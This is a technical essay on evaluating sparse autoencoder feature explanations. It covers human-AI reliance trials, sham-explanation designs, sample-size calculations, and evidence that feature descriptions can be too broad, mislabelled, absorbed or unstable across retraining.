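| Condition | Correct when the AI is right | Correct when the AI is wrong | Overall, AI 80% accurate | Overall, AI 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 88% | 55% | 81.4% | 74.8% |
| Explanation A | 95% | 35% | 83% | 71% |
| Explanation B | 88% | 63% | 83% | 78% |

Both explanations raise accuracy from 81.4 to 83 per cent, so they would look equally good in a trial that reported only this figure. But A makes reviewers accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong, and the share of wrong answers they accept rises from 45 to 65 per cent. B helps reviewers catch errors without changing their decisions on right answers. A improves accuracy only when the AI is right more than about 74 per cent of the time, so if the AI moves to a hospital with unfamiliar patients and its accuracy falls to 60 per cent, reviewers with A do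 worse than reviewers with no explanation.

Complementarity also depends on the AI's accuracy. Suppose reviewers working alone would get 76 per cent right in either hospital. In the first hospital, both explanations give complementarity, because reviewers get 83 per cent right with either one, which is better than the AI's 80 and their own 76. In the second, reviewers with B still do better than they would alone, but reviewers with A do worse.

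These calculations assume that people keep treating right answers and wrong answers as they did before the AI got worse, but someone who notices more errors may become more suspicious. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared several roles for an AI and found that the best one depended on the AI's accuracy. An "Analyzer", which supported the decision without directly recommending an answer, reduced both overreliance and underreliance when the AI was inaccurate. A "Devil's Advocate" reduced overreliance at either level of accuracy but increased underreliance. A trial is therefore weak evidence about how people would use a more or less accurate AI, unless the researchers vary the accuracy themselves.

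Explanation A has a close counterpart in real data. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, and the paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The fall in overriding was not significant, but the confidence interval for the rate with explanations runs from roughly 32 to 44 per cent, which includes both a serious loss and a modest gain.

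A single figure for overreliance also combines two problems that need different remedies. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates following the AI too often from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose a reviewer's own answer differs from the AI's in 100 cases, of which the AI is right in 60 and she is right in 40. She follows the AI 70 times, in 50 of the 60 cases where it is right and 20 of the 40 where it is wrong. She therefore makes 70 correct decisions, 50 by following the AI and 20 by keeping her own answer.

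If the information on the screen is always enough to tell who is right, an ideal reader gets all 100 decisions correct. An ideal reader who must follow the AI exactly 70 times gets 90 correct, because he follows all 60 right answers and 10 wrong ones. The reviewer therefore loses 10 decisions by following the AI too often and 20 by choosing the wrong cases. Telling her to trust the AI less could recover only the 10. To recover the other 20, she needs information that helps her distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which feature explanations are supposed to provide.

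### Four conditions and a sham

Before recruiting anyone, researchers should check that the task leaves room for improvement. Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) that an ideal reader who has the input and the AI's answer gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. SAE features are an explanation of this kind. A feature for an enlarged heart may save a doctor time or remind her to look, but it adds no information to the record that the model read. Such explanations can help only because people don't extract everything from a record, so the trial needs a task where reviewers miss something that matters to the decision.

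The same paper suggests estimating the largest possible gain from past data. In an example based on chest X-ray records, someone who used the inputs perfectly would score about a quarter higher than someone who ignored them and always made the same choice. The next step is to subtract the gain that doctors already achieve unaided. If little remains, a trial that finds no effect is more likely to reflect the task's limited room for improvement than a poor explanation.

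The trial should randomly assign reviewers to four conditions: no AI, a prediction only, a prediction with a real explanation, and a prediction with a sham explanation. A sham explanation looks like a real one but contains no information about the case. Researchers have used such placebo explanations in other settings. The trial could present explanations as trials of concept bottleneck models do, with named concepts beside a prediction.

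| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Prediction only against no AI | The effect of seeing the AI's answer |
| Real explanation against prediction only | The whole effect of adding the explanation |
| Sham explanation against prediction only | The effect of having something that looks like an explanation |
| Real explanation against sham explanation | The effect of what the explanation reports about the case |

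Buçinca and colleagues ran an experiment with all of these conditions except the sham. People judged from photographs whether a meal contained more than a certain share of fat. They were right 46 per cent of the time on their own, 68 per cent with the AI's answer, and 74 per cent with the answer and an explanation. Without a sham, we can't tell how much of the six-point gain from adding explanations came from their content. The simulated AI was right 75 per cent of the time, so people with explanations did about as well as they would have by accepting every answer.

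For SAE features, a sham explanation could keep the layout and activations but swap the descriptions between features. This design is a new proposal and has not been tested in a trial. A fully random swap would be too obvious, because an editor who saw "interstitial edema" beside a football story would know something was wrong. Researchers should instead take the replacement descriptions from another article that the classifier gave the same label, chosen at random whether or not the label was correct for that article.

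An editor checking a Sports label might then see "league tables" and "player transfers", taken from another article labelled Sports. These phrases suit the label, which she can already see, but add no information about the story. Some will fit the story by chance, and researchers should leave those in, because editors would soon become suspicious if the phrases never matched the text.

When researchers swap descriptions to create the sham condition, they have to move the example passages too, or the mismatch will be visible. Marks on the words that activated a feature can also reveal the swap, since a highlighted "goalkeeper" would look odd beside the description "player transfers". The simplest solution is to hide these marks in both the real and the sham condition. Because the sham deceives people, researchers should use past cases with known outcomes and explain the swap to participants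 afterwards. They can also ask participants whether the explanations seemed genuine. If most people in the sham condition spotted the swap, the comparison has failed.

Researchers should also check that the real descriptions are accurate. If a third of them are wrong, reviewers in the real-explanation condition are seeing some false descriptions too, and the trial will underestimate how much good descriptions could help. Real explanations can also beat the sham without improving decisions. This happens when people do worse with the sham than with the prediction alone, but no better with real explanations. A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool should therefore look first at how real explanations compare with the prediction alone.

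### How many people a trial needs

Overreliance can occur only when the AI is wrong, so the number of AI errors that reviewers see largely determines how much a trial can detect. Explanation B raised success on these cases from 55 to 63 per cent. Researchers usually want 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that really exists. With the usual 5 per cent significance level, the standard approximation for the number of error cases in each condition is

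$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Setting $p_1 = 0.55$ and $p_2 = 0.63$ gives about 590 AI errors per condition. If each person sees two AI errors, that is about 295 people per condition, or 1,180 for all four. If the AI is 80 per cent accurate, each person has to review ten cases to see two errors. Detecting the corresponding rise in overall accuracy, from 81.4 to 83 per cent, would take about 9,000 decisions per condition, compared with 2,950 for the method that counts errors, and it would still not separate A from B.

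The figure of 295 treats every answer as independent, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other. A careless reviewer misses both errors, and a careful one catches both. If $m$ is the number of errors each person sees and $\rho$ measures how alike one person's answers are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the required number of answers grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.2. With two errors per person, the trial needs 708 answers from 354 people in each condition. With twenty errors per person, it needs 2,832 answers from 142 people in each condition. Giving each person ten times as many errors reduces the number of people needed by only 60 per cent.

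Cases also differ, so if everyone sees the same few errors, the result may depend on how hard those errors are. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) accounts for differences between people and between tasks with a mixed-effects model, which estimates the two separately. Researchers planning a trial should also use many different errors and spread them across participants.

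A study can save money by showing people more errors than the AI would normally make, but this may make them warier of the AI than its real users would be. Schemmer and colleagues used a classifier that was 86 per cent accurate, but chose reviews so that it was wrong on eight of the sixteen that each person judged.

Detecting a smaller effect takes a far larger trial, so a small trial that finds no improvement can't rule out a useful one. Detecting an improvement from 55 to 59 per cent would take about 2,400 error cases per condition. Guo, Ustun and Hullman cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality, so planners have little reason to expect a large effect.

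### What cheaper measures miss

Because of numbers like these, researchers often measure something easier. They commonly test whether people can guess what the model will do. Buçinca and colleagues compared this test with real decisions, using the same photographs of meals and two kinds of explanation. One kind listed the ingredients the AI had recognized, and the other showed four similar meals. These resemble the lists of concepts and the example passages in feature explanations.

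In the guessing task, 183 people saw each meal's true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. They were right 64 per cent of the time whether the explanation used example meals or ingredient lists. In the decision task, other participants judged the meals themselves. When the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 63 per cent of the time with example meals and 48 per cent with ingredient lists. The guessing task did not show this difference. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that guessing forces people to study the explanation, while someone making a decision can skip it and accept the AI's answer.

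Choosing an explanation by participants' ratings would have meant choosing the wrong one. In the decision task, 65 per cent of participants put more trust in the AI that showed ingredient lists, and 63 per cent preferred it, although they caught fewer of its errors. In the guessing task, most people preferred the example meals. Eleven people who talked through their decisions aloud also mostly preferred the examples, and the researchers suspect that talking made them think harder. Researchers should therefore run interviews separately from the main trial, though interviews can be useful for finding out why an explanation confuses people.

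*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* measures the gap between what people report and what they do. Participants who said they relied on the AI followed its advice more often, but their ratings accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation in how often people followed it. Ratings accounted for even less of the variation in the use of explanations, about 7 per cent. People who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI, so a tool that encourages checking might get worse ratings as a result.

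Agreement with the AI can be coincidental, as Papantonis and Belle (2023) point out in *Why not both?*, although it looks more objective because it is a behaviour. If reviewers alone are right 76 per cent of the time, the AI is right 80 per cent and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on about 66 per cent of yes-or-no questions without reviewers ever seeing the AI's answers. Counting how often reviewers switch to the AI's answer after seeing it removes the coincidence, but people also switch because they feel unsure of themselves or lack time. Papantonis and Belle therefore ask participants how confident they are in their first answer.

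In the invented example, agreement would be a misleading measure even if it were measured perfectly. Reviewers accept 79.4 per cent of the AI's answers when they see only its prediction, 89 per cent with explanation A and 77.8 per cent with explanation B. Ranked by agreement, A is clearly the best and B is worse than no explanation.

### The four tasks in the 2026 survey

Researchers who study SAEs have begun to propose standard tests with people. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, set out five dimensions for judging such research. One is human interpretability, which they define as whether explanations improve people's understanding, prediction and decisions about a model's behaviour. They propose four tasks to measure it:

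1. **Prediction.** People see an explanation and predict what the model will do on new inputs.
2. **Identification.** People see an output with an error in it and look for the cause.
3. **Intervention.** People propose a fix, and researchers test whether it works.
4. **Agreement.** Several people interpret the same feature, and researchers measure how far they agree.

The prediction task is the same as the guessing task, so success in it is poor evidence that people will make better decisions about single cases. The task is more useful for someone deciding whether to deploy a model, because she has to anticipate how the model will behave on inputs she hasn't seen. Barez and colleagues compare accuracy with and without an explanation, and a fair test for her would also need that comparison. They don't include a sham explanation, so they can't separate the effect of an explanation's content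 from the effect of people being more attentive when they have one.

The identification task suits an engineer who wants to know why her classifier confuses Business and Sci/Tech. It doesn't suit an instructor with a flagged essay, because participants in the task know from the start that the output is wrong. The hard part for the instructor is deciding whether there is an error, and rejecting a correct output is also a mistake. Researchers also need to know the true cause of each error. They can plant the errors themselves, although planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

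The intervention task gives the most convincing evidence of the four, because the outcome doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If engineers with feature explanations repair more errors than engineers without them, the explanations were useful for repair. The proposed measure is the difference between the two groups' success rates. The test should also check for new errors, since an engineer could stop a classifier from filing technology stories under Business by making it avoid the Business label altogether.

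Agreement is the measure furthest from a decision. The survey measures it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement people would reach by chance. Low agreement is a warning, but high agreement is less informative, because ten readers can all give a feature the same wrong meaning. Yet for SAEs, the survey's table of priorities lists consistency between descriptions, whether people or models wrote them, as the human aspect to emphasize. A laboratory that followed this advice could report good human interpretability without anyone having used a feature to make a decision.

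None of the four tasks has a person accept or reject an output without knowing whether it is correct. A fifth task could do this under the four conditions above, with results reported separately for the AI's right and wrong answers. Barez and colleagues call their framework a starting point, though they acknowledge that human studies are expensive.

### Choices to make before the trial starts

Practical choices, such as who takes part, can decide the result. Barez and colleagues note that an explanation may be clear to an interpretability researcher but opaque to an expert in the subject, or the other way round. For example, a radiologist knows what cardiomegaly is but may mistake an activation of 0.9 for a probability, while a researcher who understands the activation can't check the X-ray.

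Most of the experiments in this section recruited online workers, who can do everyday tasks such as judging a meal, so their results are less informative about specialist work. Papantonis and Belle chose a task that drew on common sense (predicting whether someone earned more than 100,000 dollars a year) because people who know nothing about a subject tend to follow the model blindly. A trial of medical features with lay participants would probably find overreliance for that reason alone.

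Few hospitals could supply 354 physicians for each condition. A trial could instead show each physician some cases with explanations and some without, in random order, so that differences between physicians largely cancel out. But what physicians learn from the features in one case may affect how they read the next. Researchers can reduce this problem by grouping the cases into blocks and varying which block comes first.

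The choice of features to show can also bias the result. Barez and colleagues complain that interpretability research often reports carefully selected examples and leaves out failures. A trial could do the same by using only cases where the features look sensible, which would show how explanations work at their best rather than in typical use. It is safer to write down a rule, such as showing the five features with the largest measured effect on the answer, and apply it to randomly chosen cases. Cases where the rule picks vague or irrelevant features have to stay in, since reviewers will meet them in practice.

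Time limits matter because people may not read explanations even when nobody hurries them. Spillner and colleagues asked online participants to predict which university students would drop out. In one task, they hid an instruction in the explanation telling readers to choose the wrong option. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 per cent missed the instruction. This was a harsh test, because the AI agreed with everyone's first answer in that task, which gave them little reason to read on. In general, participants spent about 46 per cent less time on the AI's advice when it agreed with them, and in 44.8 per cent of all cases they spent less than five seconds on it.

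Reading explanations also takes time away from other checks. In Spillner's study, participants given written explanations spent about four times as long on their second answer as those given none. A trial should therefore copy the time pressure of the real job and record how long each decision takes. If a feature explanation adds 30 seconds, a fair comparison would give other reviewers an extra 30 seconds with the original record.

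All these choices let researchers favour a result after seeing the data. A trial with ten independent comparisons, each tested at the 5 per cent level, has a 40 per cent chance of at least one positive finding when no effect exists. Preregistration limits this problem by publicly recording the plan before the first participant starts. For feature explanations, the plan should make reviewers' success on cases the AI gets wrong the main outcome, and state how large a drop in their success on cases it gets right would be acceptable. It should also fix the rule for choosing features, the number of participants, the method for handling repeated answers, and the reasons for excluding anyone.

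The exclusion rule needs particular care. Spillner and colleagues planned to use a hidden instruction to exclude people who weren't taking the task seriously. When almost everyone missed it, they checked and found that people who answered quickly were no less accurate. They concluded that the test was badly designed, kept the participants, and presented the whole analysis as exploratory. If they had applied the filter as planned, they would have excluded most of the people who used the explanations in the ordinary way, by glancing at them.

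## Whether a feature's description matches what the feature does

A trial that compares real descriptions with swapped ones makes sense only if most of the real ones are accurate. Accuracy depends first on the features, because nobody can correctly describe a feature if the texts that activate it have nothing in common.

### Whether people can see the pattern

One way to study this is to test features without descriptions, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) did in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They used an odd-one-out task, which researchers had earlier applied to lists of words. The participant sees five snippets of text, each 32 tokens long. Four activate the same feature at a similar strength, and the fifth comes from texts that activate other features but not this one. Highlights mark the activating tokens in the four and a few random tokens in the fifth, so the participant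 can't identify it just by checking for highlights. Random guessing is right 20 per cent of the time.

Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves on 56 features from a small language model. They were right 65 per cent of the time on average, and 78 per cent when the snippets came from the strongest activations. They scored above 80 per cent on a third of the features and below 30 per cent on one in seven. Most features have a pattern that a person can see, and a few seem to have none. But SAE researchers may see patterns that a doctor or an editor would miss. The scores for individual features are also imprecise, because Paulo and Belrose saw only 10 to 20 sets of snippets for a typical feature, and 8 right answers out of 10 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent.

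Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model, did the same task, and its scores correlated with the human ones at 0.84. Scores from tests of written descriptions correlated less well with the human scores, at 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection, so people can easily spot the pattern in a feature whose description scores poorly. Paulo and Belrose argue that a person may understand a feature without being able to describe it in a few words. If they are right, example passages could help a reviewer more than the description, though they take longer to read.

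Earlier studies of image-recognition networks showed people two images and asked them to choose the one that strongly activated a certain part of the network. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Good results on this task are weak evidence about a reviewer's situation, because the task contrasts strong activation with none, and the features a reviewer sees may be only weakly active.

Predicting activation from a description is closer to what a reviewer does. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a new way to train SAEs, includes a small test of this with three annotators. For each feature, an annotator read texts that activate it, wrote a description of at most 30 words, and used the description to predict which of 15 new texts would activate the feature. Each annotator did this for 30 features, making 450 predictions. GPT-5-mini, the language model intended to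 serve as a judge, agreed with the annotators on 97.3 per cent of predictions. The annotators' scores for each feature correlated with the model's at 0.74 on average, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators.

Most of the predictions are easy, which inflates the 97.3 per cent. In one published example, for a feature for round or circular shapes, nine of the 15 test texts have nothing to do with shapes or the word "round", and anyone would reject them. The only hard one mentions the "eleventh round" of a racing series. If three texts out of 15 activate a feature, two raters who reject all 15 agree perfectly, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. The correlation of 0.74 is a better guide because it depends on whether people and the model find the same features hard.

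Even so, a person and a language model can agree because they share a misreading. The annotators also used descriptions they had written themselves after reading the examples, whereas a reviewer gets someone else's description, usually without having studied the examples behind it.

A much harder test is to predict a feature's activations from its description and replace the real activations with the predictions. If the description captured everything about the feature, the language model's performance would show almost no drop. Paulo and Belrose tried this in an earlier paper and report mostly negative results. Descriptions good enough to sort texts in a test can therefore leave out much of what the model uses.

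### Descriptions that are too broad

When a language model describes a feature from texts that activate it, the easiest description to write is one general enough to cover them all. Those texts don't show where the feature stops activating. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi as showing that descriptions written this way are superficial and oversimplified.

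Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model examples that activate a feature and asked it to write similar texts. In preliminary experiments, adding the feature's automated description to the request made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. After reading samples, they concluded that the descriptions were sometimes too general and imprecise. They give no figures for this, but it suggests that a description can mislead a language model even when the model also has the examples.

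A description that is too broad can mislead an editor both when the feature is active and when it is inactive. Suppose a feature responds only to match scores but is described as "sport". If it is active on a business story that quotes a score, the editor may think the model treated the whole story as sport. If it is inactive on a profile of a retired goalkeeper, she may think the model failed to detect that the profile is about sport.

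### The "reasoning" feature that responds to adverbs

A description can also name the wrong concept, which is likely when the concept is abstract and usually appears with particular words. Several research groups have looked for reasoning features by comparing activations on worked solutions with activations on ordinary text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested what this method finds in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features whose activations differed most between the two kinds of text.

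Researchers first inserted a few words that strongly activate a given feature into ordinary web text. This noticeably raised activation for between 45 and 90 per cent of the candidate features, depending on the combination. Three added tokens in a 64-token passage were often enough, although the passage contained no more reasoning than before.

For each feature that passed, Ma and colleagues asked another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to guess what the feature responds to and then write two kinds of counterexamples: texts without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning texts that should not. A text without reasoning counted only if it reached at least half the highest activation on the original reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted only if it stayed below a twentieth of that activation. They examined 248 features in this way and judged none to be a genuine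 reasoning feature.

Feature 1123 in Gemma-3-4B-Instruct shows how convincing such a feature can look. One text that strongly activates it is a worked subtraction problem in which Jane has 7 stickers and gives 4 away. Another is a plan for an answer about user interfaces, beginning with the importance of consistency. Anyone who read these examples would probably describe the feature as "step-by-step reasoning".

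But the feature is also strongly active on this sentence: "To serve the colony effectively, I first comprehensively filtered the water supply." The full text reports a series of chores and contains no argument or calculation. The feature responds to a first-person pattern that combines adverbs such as "effectively" and "thoroughly" with sequence words such as "first" and "next". When Gemini rewrote the sticker problem without that pattern but kept the subtraction, the feature did not respond.

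Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why sparse training favours features like this. They write the model's activity on a reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction for a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and $a$ is its strength. The second term stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. Its overall strength is $b$, and $g$ divides it at random among many other directions. A penalty of $\lambda$ on activations subtracts $\lambda/2$ from each amount and sets any amount smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero.

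Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the second term covers 100 directions, and $\lambda$ is 0.4, which makes the cut-off 0.2. The cue has all its strength in one direction, so it shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The reasoning has a typical strength of 0.1 in each direction, so most of it falls below the cut-off. By the paper's theorem, at most about 5 per cent of the reasoning's energy (the sum of the squared amounts) survives, compared with 64 per cent of the cue's. The autoencoder therefore discards most of the reasoning and keeps the word that goes with it. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK. They call the model simplified because it leaves out how autoencoders learn their directions.

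The experiments are limited because Gemini both wrote the counterexamples and made the final classification. Reasoning may also be spread across many features, which a search for single features can't detect. And Gemini wrote the counterexamples specifically to find cases where the label "reasoning" is wrong, so they are not a sample of what a reviewer would see. In ordinary use, most texts that activate the feature might well contain reasoning. Whether the label would mislead a reviewer depends on how often the feature is active without reasoning.

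### Features that miss what their descriptions cover

A feature can also stay inactive on a text that fits its description. Descriptions are usually written from texts that activate the feature, so that process can't reveal this problem. Tian and colleagues measured it with the generated texts mentioned above. For each feature, they collected 15 activating examples, had a language model write 10 similar texts, and recorded the share that activated the feature, which they call its sensitivity.

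Of 1,347 features that seemed well understood, with descriptions scoring at least 0.9 on an automated test, 82 (about 6 per cent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they failed to activate on at least half the texts that should have activated them. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. To check whether bad test texts explained the failures, annotators rated 102 texts without knowing where each came from. They rated 79 per cent of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent of texts that did activate it.

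The 6 per cent figure may not hold for features in general. Tian and colleagues had to exclude rare features and those that need a long passage of context, which removed 79 per cent of the features in the largest autoencoders. Sensitivity also fell as autoencoders grew, from an average of between 0.92 and 0.94 with about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. Larger autoencoders offer more specific concepts, which reviewers would welcome, but when a feature is inactive, reviewers have weaker evidence that its concept is absent.

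One cause of these gaps is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one's work. Imagine that a model's activity on a report of a tennis final contains 3 units of a "sport" direction and 4 units of a "tennis" direction at right angles to it. Two separate features would need activations of 3 and 4. A single feature that points along the combined direction needs only one activation:

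$$\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$$

When training penalizes activations, the combined feature lowers the penalty from 7 to 5. With TopK, which limits how many features can be active, it takes one place instead of two. Both methods therefore favor an autoencoder that leaves the sport feature inactive on tennis stories. Jin and colleagues prove this for a simple case with two features. The sport feature then means "sport, except tennis", but its description is still "sport", because the examples it is based on include no tennis and so don't show the exception. An engineer who finds the feature inactive on misfiled tennis stories may wrongly conclude that the classifier failed to recognize them as sport.

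Sometimes the general feature disappears. In Jin and colleagues' example of this splitting, a feature for mathematics breaks up into features for algebra, geometry and so on. Each of these may have an accurate description. But if the model treats all mathematics alike, the reader never sees the concept it uses. A ranking of features by their effect may also place the narrower features low, because each accounts for only a small part of the concept's effect.

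### What an active feature allows a reader to conclude

A feature's false alarms and misses together determine how much a reader can conclude from seeing it on the screen. For example, a hypothetical feature might represent a concept that occurs in 1 per cent of texts, and be active on 60 per cent of the texts that contain the concept and 1 per cent of those that don't.

Among 10,000 texts, 100 contain the concept, and the feature is active on 60 of them. It is also active on 99 of the other 9,900. The chance that a text contains the concept when the feature is active is therefore

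$$\frac{60}{60 + 99} \approx 0.38$$

When the feature is active, the chance that the concept is present rises from 1 per cent to 38 per cent. The description is therefore informative, but a reader who assumes the concept is present whenever the feature is active will be wrong more often than right. The description also does well on the usual kind of test, since predicting the feature's activity from the presence of the concept would be right for 98.6 per cent of these texts.

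The result depends heavily on how common the concept is:

| Share of texts with the concept | Chance of the concept when the feature is active | Chance of the concept when the feature is inactive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 87% | 4% |
| 50% | 98% | 29% |

The bottom row corresponds to a test in which half the texts contain the concept, and there the feature looks almost flawless. A hospital looking for a rare complication is in the situation shown in the top row. To tell reviewers how far to trust a description, researchers therefore have to measure it on the mix of cases that the reviewers see.

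A wrong feature description does less harm when a doctor can check it against the patient's chart, as she can with "cardiomegaly". The chart doesn't show whether the model reached the diagnosis by reasoning, so for a concept like this she has to rely on the feature alone.

Agreement among several features is weaker evidence when they respond to the same words, because they make their errors together. If two features with the rates above made their errors independently, seeing both activate would raise the chance that a concept with a frequency of 1 per cent was present to 97 per cent. In the study of reasoning features, 1123 was one of at least three in the same layer that responded to first-person planning phrases such as "First, I need to". A single well-organized paragraph about chores could activate all three, and a screen that listed them would look like strong evidence of reasoning.

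### Features with more than one meaning

SAEs are supposed to separate the mixed meanings of neurons, but they don't always succeed. Training them to activate few features causes absorption, and it also encourages them to combine concepts that often occur together into a single feature. The description of such a feature will usually name whichever concept dominates the examples that activate it most strongly.

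Paulo and Belrose looked for such mixtures with a variant of the odd-one-out task. All five snippets activated the same feature, but four came from one tenth of its activation range and the fifth from another. If a feature had a single meaning and were simply on or off, strong and weak examples would look alike, and nobody could do better than chance, which is 20 per cent. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, found the odd one out 51 per cent of the time when four snippets came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, but only about 13 per cent of the time when four came from the weakest tenth and one from the strongest.

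Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features can't both have a single meaning and be simply on or off. Some may measure degree. A feature for anger, for example, could respond weakly to irritation and strongly to rage, and its description would still be fair. But accuracy did not rise steadily with the distance between the tenths, so they found no clear sign that degree explains the results. If a feature doesn't measure degree, a reviewer would need different descriptions for its weak and strong activations, much as the Arabic-script feature is reliable only when strongly active. No person did this version of the task, so it doesn't show whether human readers would notice the change in meaning.

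### Features that change with retraining

Even an accurate description applies to a feature of one particular autoencoder, and another autoencoder trained on the same data may not have that feature. Another 2025 paper by the two researchers behind the odd-one-out task, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30 per cent of their features. Many different sets of directions meet the training goal about equally well.

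Two hospitals could run the same diagnostic model with separately trained autoencoders and show their doctors different concepts for the same patient. Both sets of concepts might be accurate, but neither would be the definitive account of what the model represents. A hospital that retrains its autoencoder would also have to recheck the feature descriptions.

The texts used to search for features also affect which features are found. Ma and colleagues ran their search on two collections of reasoning texts and compared the top 100 features from each. In the six comparisons they report, between 11 and 32 features appeared on both lists.

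*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. In automated tests, the feature descriptions scored about as well as those for trained models. One likely reason is that even a random network turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so a feature can respond to that word and be described accurately. Features of trained models may still be meaningful, but a readable feature with a high score may only reflect a pattern in the text, and the score isn't evidence that the model learned to use that pattern.

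### Why the description may not give the effect

A feature that responds to "cat" can push the model towards "cute", so a description of what activates a feature may not describe its effect. Liu and Deng explain this by describing a feature's encoder weights as reading from the model's activity and its decoder direction as writing to it. Either can be easy to interpret when the other is not.

Both can be compared with the model's vocabulary without running any text through it. Let $e_i$ be the encoder weights for feature $i$ and $d_i$ its decoder direction. The model has a table $W_E$ that turns input tokens into numbers and a table $W_U$ that turns its final activity into scores for the next token. Then

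$$\text{input scores} = e_i\,W_E^{\top} \qquad \text{output scores} = \mathrm{Norm}(d_i)\,W_U$$

The first formula scores how strongly each token in the vocabulary would activate the feature, and the second scores how strongly the feature would promote each token. Norm stands for the rescaling that the model applies before it outputs a token.

In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, many features recognize a coherent group of input tokens, but almost none promote a coherent group of output tokens. By the last layer, more than half promote a coherent output group, and few recognize a coherent input group. A description such as "responds to the word *discharge*" may therefore be accurate for an early feature without describing its effect on the model's answer. Across the layers of two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of features passed the test for coherent output tokens. That fraction depends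 on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose by inspection, so the trend across layers is more informative than the fraction itself.

They checked the output scores by removing active features (subtracting each one's contribution $z_i d_i$ from the model's activity). They paired features that promoted a coherent group of tokens with features of similar size that didn't. Removing the feature with the coherent group caused the larger change in the score of its main associated token in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and layer.

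Other features act mainly on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from one position in a text to another. Liu and Deng identified features that should influence which positions a token draws information from, and removed them. In each test, the typical effect on attention was at least 43 times as large as that of removing a comparable feature. A list of words would not reveal this effect. An accurate description of such a feature might be "makes the model attend to the dosage mentioned earlier", but a description based on the texts that activate it would probably be only "medication".

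A doctor who reads "cardiomegaly" beside a diagnosis of heart failure can't tell whether the feature supported the diagnosis, counted against it or made no difference. She would need to know what happened to the diagnosis when the feature was removed in her patient's case. Liu and Deng didn't test this. They removed features on the texts that activated them most strongly and looked at single tokens or the next layer's attention, and they didn't ask anyone to read the results.

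A feature's name may not match its effect. Ma and colleagues amplified the three highest-ranked candidate "reasoning" features in a larger Gemma model and gave it problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. The model solved 26.7 per cent of the problems without amplification, and 20.0, 10.0 and 26.7 per cent with each feature amplified in turn. None of the features improved the model's score, though the differences are uncertain because there were so few problems.

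### Whether the scores can guide repairs

Most designers who want better features measure their progress with SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. Chanin (2026) audited six of these tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and recommends dropping two. One measures whether switching off features removes a false association, such as a classifier linking a profession with a gender. The other measures whether switching off the features for one category leaves other categories intact. At some settings, both tests gave autoencoders worse scores the longer they trained.

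The score for automated descriptions was more consistent. When Chanin repeated the test on one autoencoder with different random choices, the average was 0.839 and the standard deviation 0.004, so a difference of more than about 0.016 between two single runs is probably real. These results don't show whether a higher score means truer features. Chanin checked other tests against artificial data with 16,384 known features, but this score can't be checked that way because those features have no meaning that anyone could describe in words.

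Small improvements are especially hard to detect. Chanin trained four similar versions of one design, three times each, and compared them on 34 measures. Only seven measures distinguished the versions with confidence. Four of those measured reconstruction, and none was the description score. On several measures, a different version scored best in each of the three training runs, so a designer who trained each version once would mostly be choosing by luck.

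Jin and colleagues propose C2R to reduce splitting and absorption. Ordinary training considers each text separately, so it doesn't penalise spreading one concept across different features in different texts. C2R adds a penalty calculated over a batch of texts. It pairs each feature with the one whose direction is most similar, takes the square root of the sum of squared activations for each of the two, and adds the results. If a concept has an activation of 1 in each of 100 texts, the sum is $\sqrt{100} = 10$ when one feature covers them all and $2\sqrt{50} \approx 14.1$ when two features cover 50 each, so training favours the single feature. C2R weights the penalty by the similarity of the two directions to keep unrelated features from merging.

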